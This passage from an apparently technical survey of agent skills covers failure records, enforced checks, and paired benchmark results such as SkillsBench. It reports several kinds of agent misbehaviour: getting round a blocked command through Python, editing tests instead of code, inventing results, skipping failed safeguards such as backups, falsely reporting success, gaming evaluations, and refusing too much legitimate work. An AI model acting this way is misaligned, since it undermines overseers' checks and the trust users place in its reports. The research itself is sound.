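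The method also works poorly when nobody knows in advance what the record should contain, or when an early detail proves important only later. If the agent learns at step 1 that a nightly job writes to the source table and doesn't record this, it will no longer have that information by step 5.

### What code can't foresee

A rule enforced in code covers only the cases its author described, and an agent can act outside those cases without meaning to. The hook for `move-table` looks for a command that deletes the source table, so it might miss one that empties the table row by row. In the experiment by Dhruv and colleagues, CodeScribe blocked a chain of shell commands, and the agent did the same work in Python, one of its permitted programs. This was harmless, but an agent could get around a safety rule in the same way.

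Automatic tests can miss a poor result for the same reason. One Fortran file in that experiment defined four kinds of number, each with a different precision. In four runs, the agent replaced them with plain integers instead of the corresponding C++ types. Every test passed, because the rest of the translated code didn't use those definitions.

A check enforced in code can also block a sensible action. If a user wants to move only this year's orders and discard the rest, the row counts will never match, and the hook will block the deletion. An agent reading the rule as text could recognise the exception and ask the user. An enforced version of Abdo and Brom's stop rule would have halted the work at all 11 recorded changes, six of which were caused by file-synchronisation software.

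Enforcing conditions on the result while leaving the method open can reduce the problem. SKILL.nb, for example, lets the agent find a new route through a changed website but still requires it to end on the right page. The hook for `move-table` likewise lets the agent copy the rows by any method. It could also let the user approve a deletion when the counts differ, which would allow the partial move without letting the agent decide when to make an exception.

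## Recorded failures and their repairs

A check can show an agent that a step has failed, but the agent still has to decide what to do next. A skill can help by listing the failures earlier users or agents ran into and the repairs that worked.

### The parts of a failure entry

A useful entry gives the symptom, the cause, the fix and a way to tell that the fix worked. The lock-timeout entry in the invented `move-table` skill has everything but the last. A fuller version might look like this:

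```markdown
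## Known failure: lock timeout during the copy
Symptom: step 3 stops with a lock timeout.
Cause: another process is using the same rows and the database
  has given up waiting.
Fix: empty the table created in step 2, then copy again in
  batches of 10,000 rows.
Fixed when: every batch finishes and the target table has the
  row count from step 1.
If it fails again: stop and report the error to the user.
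```

The symptom must be something the agent can observe, because the agent uses it to find the right entry. The cause helps the agent judge whether the fix applies. For example, a copy can also stop because the disk is full, and smaller batches wouldn't free any space. The entry includes a test because an error message can disappear while the problem remains. If the agent restarted the copy without emptying the target table, the copy might finish but leave thousands of duplicate rows.

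Jiang and colleagues, who compared skills with workflow memory, used a template with most of these parts. It has a place for each failure's signal and mitigation, but not for its cause. When something goes wrong, the agent must stop, match the latest output to a listed failure, apply the fix and rerun the checks.

A bare warning such as "Watch out for lock timeouts" is much less useful than a recorded repair. It might prompt the agent to copy in batches from the start, which would prevent some timeouts, but the agent would have to work out its own repair for any that still happened. A warning can raise p, the chance of getting a step right, while a recorded repair raises r, the chance of recovering from a mistake. A step ends badly with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so halving either factor helps equally. With p = 0.98 and r = 0.5, an agent finishes 50 steps about 61% of the time. Halving one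 factor raises this to 78%, and halving both raises it to 88%. Real gains would be smaller, because an entry helps only with the failure it describes.

GitHub's *Awesome Copilot* guide to agent skills separates warnings from repairs, putting "never do X because Y" under gotchas and "if you see X, try Y" under troubleshooting. A short entry is not enough when one symptom has many possible causes. For these cases, Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes runbook skills, which start from an alert or error message and lead the agent through an investigation.

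A script's error message can also serve as a failure entry. In an example from Agent Skills, a form-filling script rejects a field name that doesn't exist and lists the valid ones. The agent can then correct the name, and the message takes up no space in the context window until the agent needs it.

### Bans with an alternative

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran a controlled experiment on rules learned from failures. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and the relevant stage of the work. In one example, an agent changes a failing test instead of fixing the code. The rule forbids this unless the task asks for a change to the test, and directs the agent to fix the code and rerun the test.

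The researchers distilled 461 recorded failures into 15 such rules and packaged them as a skill. They ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 other tasks, three times each with the skill and three times without. Every task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the skill, the share of abnormal runs, in which the agent for example exceeded its task or invented a result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

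Many of the runs that stopped being abnormal did not become successes. If no run counted as both abnormal and successful, the share that was neither rose from 9.3% to 38.3%. Dai and Wang say the main limitation is that agents with the rules refuse too much legitimate work. The traps also make mistakes much more common than they are in ordinary use.

Dai and Wang cite evidence that bans work better than positive instructions for coding agents. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests the opposite, at least for rules that go against a model's habits. Models followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that conflicted with it. The paper proposes replacing a ban with explicit steps for the alternative, but didn't test this. Until someone does, it seems sensible to include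 both the ban and the alternative, as Dai and Wang's format does.

### Meta's playbooks

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which agents run experiments on large recommendation models. An experiment typically takes three to seven days, and one training job can use hundreds of hours of processor time, so repeating a known mistake wastes a lot of time and computation.

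Each model has a playbook, a text file that the agent reads at the start of a session. It lists the important code files, the conventions for naming settings, the command for validating a change and the settings for submitting a training job. It also records successful strategies and "dead ends", which are past errors with their causes and fixes. It presents the dead ends as "DO NOT" instructions and the normal procedure as numbered steps. After each iteration, which takes one idea from proposal to analysed result, the system reviews the record of the agent's actions and updates the playbook.

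After three jobs failed on one generation of graphics processors, the system recorded the problem and switched to a more stable generation. When two software packages didn't match, it recorded a compatible version. When a saved copy of a model expired, it began looking up the latest valid copy. The last fix will probably stay useful longest, because it gives a way to find the right value instead of the value itself.

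Other systems also record failures. *Agentic-J* (2026), an agent for analysing microscope images, has one database for working code and another for past errors. Before the SKILL.md format existed, *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that corrected and discarded stored procedures after feedback.

To measure whether Meta's playbooks helped, Li and colleagues counted "major fix steps" over 31 iterations on one recommendation model. These are logged actions the agent took to recover from operational failures, such as a failed training job, the wrong hardware setting or a package mismatch. The count excludes debugging the code for a new idea, because that depends on the difficulty of the idea and the ability of the language model. This exclusion is reasonable for judging the playbook, but it leaves out some of the effort spent fixing mistakes.

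Major fix steps fell from 4.0 per iteration at the start to 1.3 as the playbook matured. At iteration 21, the underlying system changed and needed different hardware, permissions and package versions. The next five iterations all required operational repairs, and the average returned to about its starting level. It then fell to 0.5 over iterations 26 to 31. Five of those six iterations needed no repairs, so all three fix steps must have occurred in the other one, which hit a new compilation bug that no earlier experience could have prevented.

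The pattern is consistent with the playbook preventing repeated errors. Whole categories of failure, such as unstable hardware and missing job settings, disappeared after the playbook recorded them. The rise at iteration 21 suggests that the agent had relied on knowledge specific to the old system.

The study covers one recommendation model, and the developers ran the evaluation themselves. It had no control group of agents working without the playbook, so other improvements could explain part of the decline. For instance, one agent found that the programs monitoring long jobs were failing after three to five hours because their context windows filled up, and it replaced them with a version that started fresh at each check. A repair like that prevents later failures even if no one records it in a playbook.

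### Recording the right cause

Auto-RecSys accepts updates to its playbooks without testing them. Li and colleagues argue that this has caused no visible harm because dead ends record real failures. But a playbook can give the wrong cause for a real failure, and the next agent may then apply a fix that doesn't work.

*Trace2Skill* (2026) compares two ways of diagnosing 33 failed runs. In one, a language model read only the log of the run. In the other, an agent could also open the files, compare the answer with the correct one and try out fixes. The two diagnoses agreed strongly in only four cases.

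When the log contained messages about parsing errors, meaning that a program couldn't read some data, the model with only the log named them as the cause in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the agent that could investigate. In one case, the model with only the log gave three causes for a failure although the output was already correct. The most noticeable message in a log may not have caused the failure, so whoever writes a failure entry should apply the fix and check that the failure goes away, if the environment allows it.

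Editing the skill is the wrong repair for some failures. *SkillClaw* (2026), a system that revises skills automatically, instructs its editing model to distinguish faults in the skill from faults in the agent and the environment. If the skill contains the right information and the agent ignored it, the model should leave the text alone. If a network is unreliable, a brief note is enough. If an agent breaks the deletion rule in `move-table`, a hook would probably help more than a second warning.

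### Knowing which runs failed

A language model writing a skill from earlier runs needs information about which runs succeeded. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having a model write two skills from the same five runs, one with the outcomes labelled and one without. Without labels, the model had to infer failures from evidence such as error messages and repeated attempts. Agents then repeated the original tasks with each skill.

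Using skills written from three successful and two failed runs, Gemini solved 74.6% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the writer had seen the labels and 40.0% when it hadn't. Gemini solved 50.0% with no skill. The table lists success rates for skills written with labels first, then for skills written without them.

| Source runs | Codex, average of three benchmarks | Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro |
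| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 successes | 74.2% / 75.7% | 79.2% / 42.3% | 66.9% / 61.5% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 71.3% / 67.9% | 76.2% / 49.2% | 63.1% / 57.7% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 71.3% / 57.4% | 74.6% / 40.0% | 54.6% / 63.8% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 68.6% / 50.4% | 70.0% / 36.9% | 50.8% / 59.2% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 63.6% / 51.6% | 69.2% / 52.3% | 56.9% / 56.9% |
| 5 failures | 46.5% / 37.1% | 47.7% / 43.1% | 46.2% / 51.5% |
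| No skill | 54.7% | 50.0% | 56.2% |

The effect of labels was clearest with Codex. They made almost no difference when every run had succeeded, but added 14 points when the set included two failures and 18 when it included three. A failed run often ends with the agent reporting success, so without a label the writer may well copy its steps as if they had worked.

The large gap for Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is harder to interpret. It was even larger when all five runs had succeeded and the writer had no failures to mistake for successes. Something besides confusion over which runs had failed must have weakened the unlabelled skills, perhaps the different instructions to the writer or chance variation between skills. On Terminal-Bench Pro, Gemini did better without labels in three of the six mixes. Labels probably help with mixed runs, but 35 points is not a good estimate of how much.

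A skill also needs to draw on at least one successful run. As the comparison with workflow memory showed, skills written from five failed runs did worse than no skill, by 2 to 11 points. Skills written from one success and four failures did better than no skill in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, though in one case by a single run. Averaged over the six combinations, success rose from 45.7% with skills from failures alone to 62.8% with one success in the set, a larger gain than the further rise to 73.8% with five successes.

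Failed runs can show what to avoid, but the template also requires steps, and a writer with no successful run has to guess them. Likewise, if no run has recovered from an error, the writer would have to guess the fix. In that case, the writer should note in the failure entry that there is no known fix and instruct the agent to stop and report the problem.

The size of the jump may be specific to this experiment. The agents were repeating the tasks that had produced the skills, so one successful run could supply a working solution to the same task. Every set contained five runs, so each extra failure replaced a success. The results don't show whether adding failures to a full set of successes would help.

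### Repairs that drop a safeguard

A repair that lets a task finish can still be a bad one to record. In Auto-RecSys, one experiment failed four times at the step that published the trained model. The system switched to a procedure without that step, and the next attempt ran without errors. Skipping publication may be harmless in an experiment, but skipping a failing step is dangerous when that step is a safeguard.

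In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks that involved editing files, uploading them and querying databases. Each task required a protective step first, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning it before uploading it. The researchers made the protective step fail in some runs and introduced random faults in others. They judged safety by what the agents had done to the files and databases, and ignored the agents' own reports.

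When the protective step failed, agents completed a sensitive operation without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6%), partly because those faults affected the protective step less often. In 39 of these 50 unsafe recoveries, the agent still finished the task, so a test of the final result alone would have counted those 39 as successes.

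Protection was also missing in 84 of 251 runs without any faults, because some models skipped the required step from the beginning. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a failed protective step, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not apply to the best current agents.

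In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues had the harness block any sensitive operation that lacked its protection. This prevented every unsafe operation, but some agents then failed to finish their tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the harness only blocked the operation, and 21 of 33 when it also listed what was missing and how to proceed safely. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The extra guidance made little difference for the other two models, in one case because the model already finished nearly every task.

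These results suggest that a recorded repair should state what must remain true even if the agent uses a different method. For example, if a backup service is down, an ordinary copy of the file protects the data just as well, as long as the agent makes it before changing the file. A copy made afterwards wouldn't preserve the original contents, even though a backup file would exist.

The lock-timeout entry in `move-table` could include two more lines:

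```markdown
Still required: writes to the source table remain stopped.
Do not: read rows without waiting for locks.
```

Many databases can let a query read rows that another process is still changing. An agent could use this to get past the timeout, and the row counts might match, but the new table could contain changes that the other process later cancelled.

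## How much skills raise task success

Even a skill with sensible steps, checks and repairs may add nothing, because the agent might have succeeded without it. Researchers therefore measure a skill's effect by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the skill.

### The paired test

A paired test runs the same task twice, with the same model, harness and starting files, but gives the agent access to the skill in only one run. A program called a verifier decides whether each run passes. *Skill Following* (2026) sorts the pairs into four groups: both runs pass, both fail, only the run with the skill passes (a "helpful flip"), or only the run without it passes (a "harmful flip").

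Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, once with a skill file and once without it. It passes 40 both times, 20 only with the skill and 5 only without it, and fails the other 35 both times. Its success rate is 45% without the skill and 60% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some differences between the two results are due to chance. Researchers often repeat each run several times for this reason.

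A gain in points doesn't take account of how much room the agent had to improve. Normalized gain does:

g = (success with skill − success without skill) / (1 − success without skill)

In the example, g = 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%, so the skill closed about 27% of the gap to a perfect score. The measure can make a small improvement look large when the agent starts near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% is a normalized gain of 50%.

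### Results from SkillsBench

SkillsBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses curated skills, meaning skills that people wrote or checked. The current version has 87 tasks in eight domains, chosen from 400 submissions. A specialist without AI would need at least an hour for each of 81 of the tasks. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at every task in each condition, or 9,396 runs in total.

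Average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, and the average normalized gain was 25.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The table shows the two extremes and the three models that ran in more than one harness.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
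| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

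Each of the three models gained 4 to 7 points more from skills in its own company's harness than in OpenHands, an open-source one. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a task's skills in 90% of runs in Gemini CLI but only 54% in OpenHands, which may explain its larger gain in Gemini CLI. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained more in Claude Code, but it opened skills slightly less often there (68%) than in OpenHands (74%), so how often it opened them can't explain the difference. The harness seems to affect what an agent does with a skill after opening it.

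The same model and harness can show different gains in different studies. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* reran the 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. All nine combinations improved, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 11.9 points, compared with 19.7 in the original run. The agents in the rerun were explicitly told to use the skills, so overlooked skills probably don't explain the smaller gain.

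The benefit also varied by domain:

| Domain | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
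| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most in domains whose specialist procedures are rare in models' training data. But the domains are small, and a few tasks strongly affect the averages. The ten tasks that improved most gained 67 points on average and account for almost half of the benchmark's overall gain. One of them, a software task about a language model's cache, rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The other 15 software tasks gained only about 6 points on average.

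In these tasks, the agents usually lacked one specific method. For example, no agent could analyse hedge funds' regulatory filings without skills, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with a skill that described where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters. In another task, agents loaded population and income data correctly but rarely built an Excel pivot table from it. A skill with the necessary programming steps raised success from 1.9% to 40.7%. However, skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points.

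### Short and exhaustive skills

Li and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files. The last column is calculated from the group averages.

| Length of skill text | Tasks | Without skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 19.0 | 30% |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 21.5 | 27% |
| Longer half, except the longest 5% | 38 | 39.3% | 14.5 | 24% |
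| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 0.7 | 1% |

Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues conclude that compact, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The group with the longest skills contains only five tasks, and the other three groups have fairly similar normalized gains. The groups also contain different tasks, and those with long skills may be harder to help with. A better test would give agents short and long skills for the same task.

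### Keeping answers out of the skills

A paired test means little if the skill contains the answer, so SkillsBench requires each skill to apply to a whole class of tasks. A skill may not include filenames, constants or expected outputs from the benchmark task, or the exact commands that solve it. An automated reviewer looks for such leaks, and people then check each submission. The task instructions never specify which skill to use.

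These rules should catch an obvious answer key, but expertise is hard to separate from hints. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the useful skills often specified the exact file format the verifier inspects or a property it tests. A professional might need the same details, so including them isn't necessarily a leak.

### Studies that found little or no gain

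Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public software-engineering skills one at a time in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They matched each skill with a real code repository and used a language model to write ten requirements based on the skill, along with tests for each requirement. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, producing 3,920 pairs of runs. In runs with the skill, the harness loaded it at the start, so the agent didn't have to find it.

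On average, agents passed 76.6% of the tests without skills and 76.9% with them. The score was identical in 69% of pairs. Using a threshold of p < 0.05, Han and colleagues classified four skills as helpful and two as harmful, and found no detectable effect for the other 92. At that threshold, up to about five of 98 useless skills could appear to have an effect by chance, so some of the six results may be false positives.

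A skill with no detectable effect may still have an effect. One of the 92 skills, for a testing tool called Vitest, raised the average score by 10.1 points, but its results varied too much to pass the statistical test. Ten requirements are too few to judge most skills individually. The average over all 3,920 pairs, which is much more informative, barely changed.

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs by an agent on 15 hacking challenges. In each challenge, the agent had to break into a program or website and find a hidden string of text. The agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each challenge three times with each of four amounts of documentation.

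| Documentation | Tokens | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier work | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The fullest documentation raised success by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 24.6. The paper's title claims more than this result supports, because the interval includes both zero and the average gain on SkillsBench. The documents weren't skill files, since the study predates the format and the agent received all the text at the start. The results are still relevant to the question of length, because the agent faced the same challenges each time. Success rose slightly with every addition, so there was no sign that exhaustive documentation hurt overall.

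*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested AGENTS.md files, which hold general project notes, on 17 real code changes from three Python projects. Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15, each task three times per condition. A few evaluations failed, leaving 288 runs.

| Project notes | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
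| Whole file always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes the agent can open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri looked at the runs that almost passed and concluded that the agents failed because the programming was difficult, not because they lacked facts about the project. In one case, the agent wrote code that retried a request after a login token had expired, but the tests required the code to refresh the token beforehand. General notes wouldn't help with this, but a skill for handling login tokens might. The study is therefore better evidence about project notes than about skills.

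The notes did change how one agent, Claude, worked, although its success rate stayed about the same across the study. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file always in context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time.

### Tasks chosen to need a skill

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose tasks. SkillsBench accepts only tasks that are much easier with skills, and its reviewers reject a task if trial runs show no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also took skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings. The 16.6-point gain is therefore an estimate of how much a good skill helps on tasks where people already expect it to help. It probably overstates the benefit of installing a typical public skill.

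*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* compared the benchmark's own skills with substitutes on the 23 SkillsBench tasks that have only one skill. For each task, it tested five relevant skills from a collection of 37,596, each used alone in place of the original. GPT-5.5 gained 13.0 points with the benchmark's skills and an average of 4.1 with the replacements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 15.9 and 10.1. Qwen3.5-27B gained only 1.4 points with the benchmark's skills and did slightly worse with the replacements than with no skill.

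A skill can match a task's topic but omit the difficult part. In one task on medical laboratory data, the skill rated most relevant covered unit conversion only for values whose units were already known. The task also required the agent to identify which values were in the wrong unit and to remove incomplete records. When the researchers reordered the five candidate skills for each task by how well they supported the operations it required, the success rate with the top-ranked skill rose by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

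Han and colleagues wrote their requirements from the skills, so a lack of relevance can't explain their result. But they didn't select requirements that agents would fail to meet without the skill. Each requirement also listed its conditions for success and the files that might need changing, so the agent may already have had some of the guidance the skill offered.

### What the agent would have done anyway

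A skill can help only if it changes what the agent does. Han and colleagues' most helpful skill covered Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. Agents used Viper in all 40 attempts with the skill but in only 20 of 40 without it. In the other 20, they often wrote their own code for reading settings, and that code failed some of the tests. The skill raised the average score from 59.6% to 77.3%.

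The effect of the Vitest skill depended on the agent. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the testing tool in only four of ten attempts. With the skill, it installed the tool and ran the tests every time, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of model and harness already installed the tool in at least nine of ten attempts, and the skill brought them no consistent benefit.

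*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agent knew while keeping the model and the skills the same. The agent, running the small model Qwen3-8B, did household tasks in a text game, with one solved example in every prompt. In one setup, the example always showed how to put an object somewhere, even if the task was to heat or clean it, and skills raised success from 42.8% to 75.4%. In the other setup, the example matched the type of task, and skills raised success only from 74.6% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that skills add less when the agent already has the procedure, though the game is much simpler than most professional work.

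Skills can still raise a score that is already high. *M4Bench* (2026) tested agents on calculating clinical measures from hospital records. Claude Opus averaged 0.800 out of 1 on 28 tasks without skills and 0.883 with them, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.038 to 0.135. Much of the improvement came from a few tasks, such as calculating a patient's rate of urine output.

Weaker models don't always gain more from skills. On SkillsBench, the weakest model gained the least. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found that skills raised partial-credit scores by a similar amount for every model (5.1 to 7.4 points), but that stronger models more often went on to meet all the requirements. Skills seem to help most when an agent doesn't know a procedure but can carry it out.

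### The feedback-bandwidth hypothesis

Chacko and colleagues have another explanation for their small gain, which they call the feedback-bandwidth hypothesis. Their agent's tools returned structured results, and the agent learned within seconds whether an attack had worked. An agent with such feedback can correct its own mistakes, so it may need less written guidance. Feedback bandwidth is high when the same action always produces the same result, and when results are structured and arrive quickly.

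If the hypothesis is right, skills should help more when the same tools return raw text instead of structured results. Chacko and colleagues haven't tested this. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the agent already succeeded in 78% of attempts without the documentation and had little room to improve.

The idea is plausible, since failing tests help software agents recover from mistakes, but the current version of SkillsBench supports it less than the February 2026 version did. Chacko and colleagues compared their result with the February version, in which healthcare gained 51.9 points, manufacturing 41.9 and software engineering 4.5. The current version has no separate healthcare domain. Industrial systems now gain slightly less than average, and cybersecurity gains slightly more.

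Fast feedback helps only if it reveals the mistake. The agents that wrote their own code instead of using Viper often tested it, and it passed their tests but failed the verifier, which checked for things the agents hadn't considered.

### Sample size and scoring

The cybersecurity and project-notes studies look more negative than they are because their samples are too small to rule out a gain of several points. Khatri calculated that a study would need about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. A study with 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Extra attempts at the same tasks help much less than extra tasks, because most tasks are either easy or impossible for a given agent.

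The average effect of skills in SWE-Skills-Bench was close to zero, and a small sample is unlikely to explain this because the benchmark covers 980 requirements. With the same model, Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the harness. However, they ran each requirement only once per condition, so some of the variation between agents could be due to chance, which can easily reverse the direction of an effect close to zero.

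The two benchmarks also score differently. SkillsBench counts a run as a success only if it passes every test, while SWE-Skills-Bench averages the share of tests passed. If a skill helps an agent pass 15 of 15 tests instead of 14, the run changes from a failure to a success under SkillsBench but gains only about 7 percentage points under SWE-Skills-Bench. This could explain part of the gap between the benchmarks, but not most of it, because more than two-thirds of the pairs in SWE-Skills-Bench had exactly the same score with and without the skill.

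The best-supported explanation is that SkillsBench has more tasks where the agent lacks a necessary procedure and the skill supplies it. Differences in feedback may also matter, but nobody has isolated their effect.

### Paired results on newer models

Newer models have since overtaken all the models in the benchmark results above. In November 2026, Chalef and colleagues published results for three recent models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, first attempted every task, and a system turned its verified successes into skills. The three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The ranges in the table cover different settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

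| Type of work | Tasks | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service for a bank | 97 | +5.2 to +8.5 | +8.5 to +15.5 | +6.4 to +8.8 |
| Using everyday apps through code | 147 | +5.2 to +18.8 | +5.2 to +6.8 | +4.5 to +5.7 |
| Office and IT operations | 625 | +9.1 to +10.2 | +10.1 to +11.4 | +8.4 to +8.6 |

Success rose with skills in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning setting and type of work. In office and IT operations, all three models did better with skills at the lowest reasoning setting than without skills at the highest.

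Chalef and colleagues work for Zep AI, which sells the system that wrote the skills. In their main tests, agents repeated tasks that a stronger model had already attempted. In the banking work, success rose by 17.0 points on tasks the stronger model had solved in all four attempts, but by only 0.6 on tasks it had never solved. The banking skills also included the names of tools that an agent couldn't guess and would otherwise have to look up, so some of the gain may come from these names rather than the procedures.

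There is less evidence that such skills help with new tasks. In an earlier experiment, the researchers tested skills on 152 office and IT tasks that hadn't been used to create them. Four combinations of model and setting improved by 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the results for the others were inconclusive.

All three models are also cheaper ones, so the results may not apply to the most capable models. The testing company Vals AI included some stronger models in the leaderboard it published in November for the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% with skills and Claude Opus 5 scored 60.4%, but the leaderboard has no scores without skills, so it doesn't show how much the skills contributed.

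## Whether skills keep long runs on course

A higher success rate doesn't show that an agent drifted less. A skill can raise success by supplying a method the agent lacked, as in the SkillsBench task on hedge funds' filings, while the agent drifts as much as before. An agent can also stick to a plan that doesn't work. Liu and colleagues' study of coding agents' plans hints at this, since GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the standard plan slightly more closely than its successful ones. The model skipped steps on easy problems and kept to the plan on hard ones, which may explain the difference, though it could also be chance.

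### What a direct measure needs

Measuring drift directly requires a record of the agent's strategy throughout a run, a baseline to compare it with, and runs of the same task with and without the skill. The baseline is the difficult part. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of goal drift, measured how far agents departed from a neutral baseline when they faced competing goals. In coding, a standard plan can serve as the baseline.

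Liu and colleagues used a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. They scored each run as

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where PPC is the share of the planned phases that occur, POC is the share that first occur in the right order, and PPF falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a PPC of 0.5, a POC of 0.5 and a PPF of 1, so it scores 0.63. The formula looks only at the first time each phase occurs. An agent could complete all four and then spend fifty steps rewriting one function without lowering its score, so the measure detects skipped phases better than late drift.

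Researchers can measure how varied an agent's attempts are even in open-ended research, which has no correct sequence of phases. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) tracked entropy, which is high when agents spread their experiments over many designs and low when they concentrate on a few. Entropy reached about 2.8 early on, fell to 0.8 as the agents converged on one base model, and later rose to 3.8. The paper attributes the later rise partly to rules in the agents' prompts that periodically required more variety.

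*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) mapped each agent's successive submissions. A language model compared submissions three at a time and chose which of two was more like the third. A program used these choices to place similar submissions close together. The maps agreed with 85% of the comparisons that the program hadn't used, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Most runs stayed in one region of the map.

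Comparing curves or maps of this kind from runs with and without a skill would measure narrowing almost directly. Of these studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without a written procedure, and that procedure was a short plan in the system prompt.

### Twenty scientific benchmarks

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on skills and narrowing. It introduces AGENT4SCI, which contains 20 benchmarks from 11 scientific fields. Each benchmark requires a machine-learning model that predicts something, such as how much carbon a forest will hold or how power will flow through an electrical grid. The agent starts from the best published model and has 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to improve on it.

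The agent never sees the test data. A second agent scores its final model, and a third audits the records for cheating. Zhong and colleagues added these precautions after a pilot study in which agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. The auditing agents found no cheating in the main runs.

The researchers measured relative improvement over the published model:

Δ = 100 × (new score − old score) / |old score|

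with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 10.4% and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, averaged 4.4%.

In the trajectories, Zhong and colleagues found a recurring pattern they call exploration collapse. Agents began with varied ideas, but once something worked they narrowed to tuning settings and combining models. For example, an agent would find in the first hour that a certain activation function (a small component of a neural network) helped, then often spend the rest of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it.

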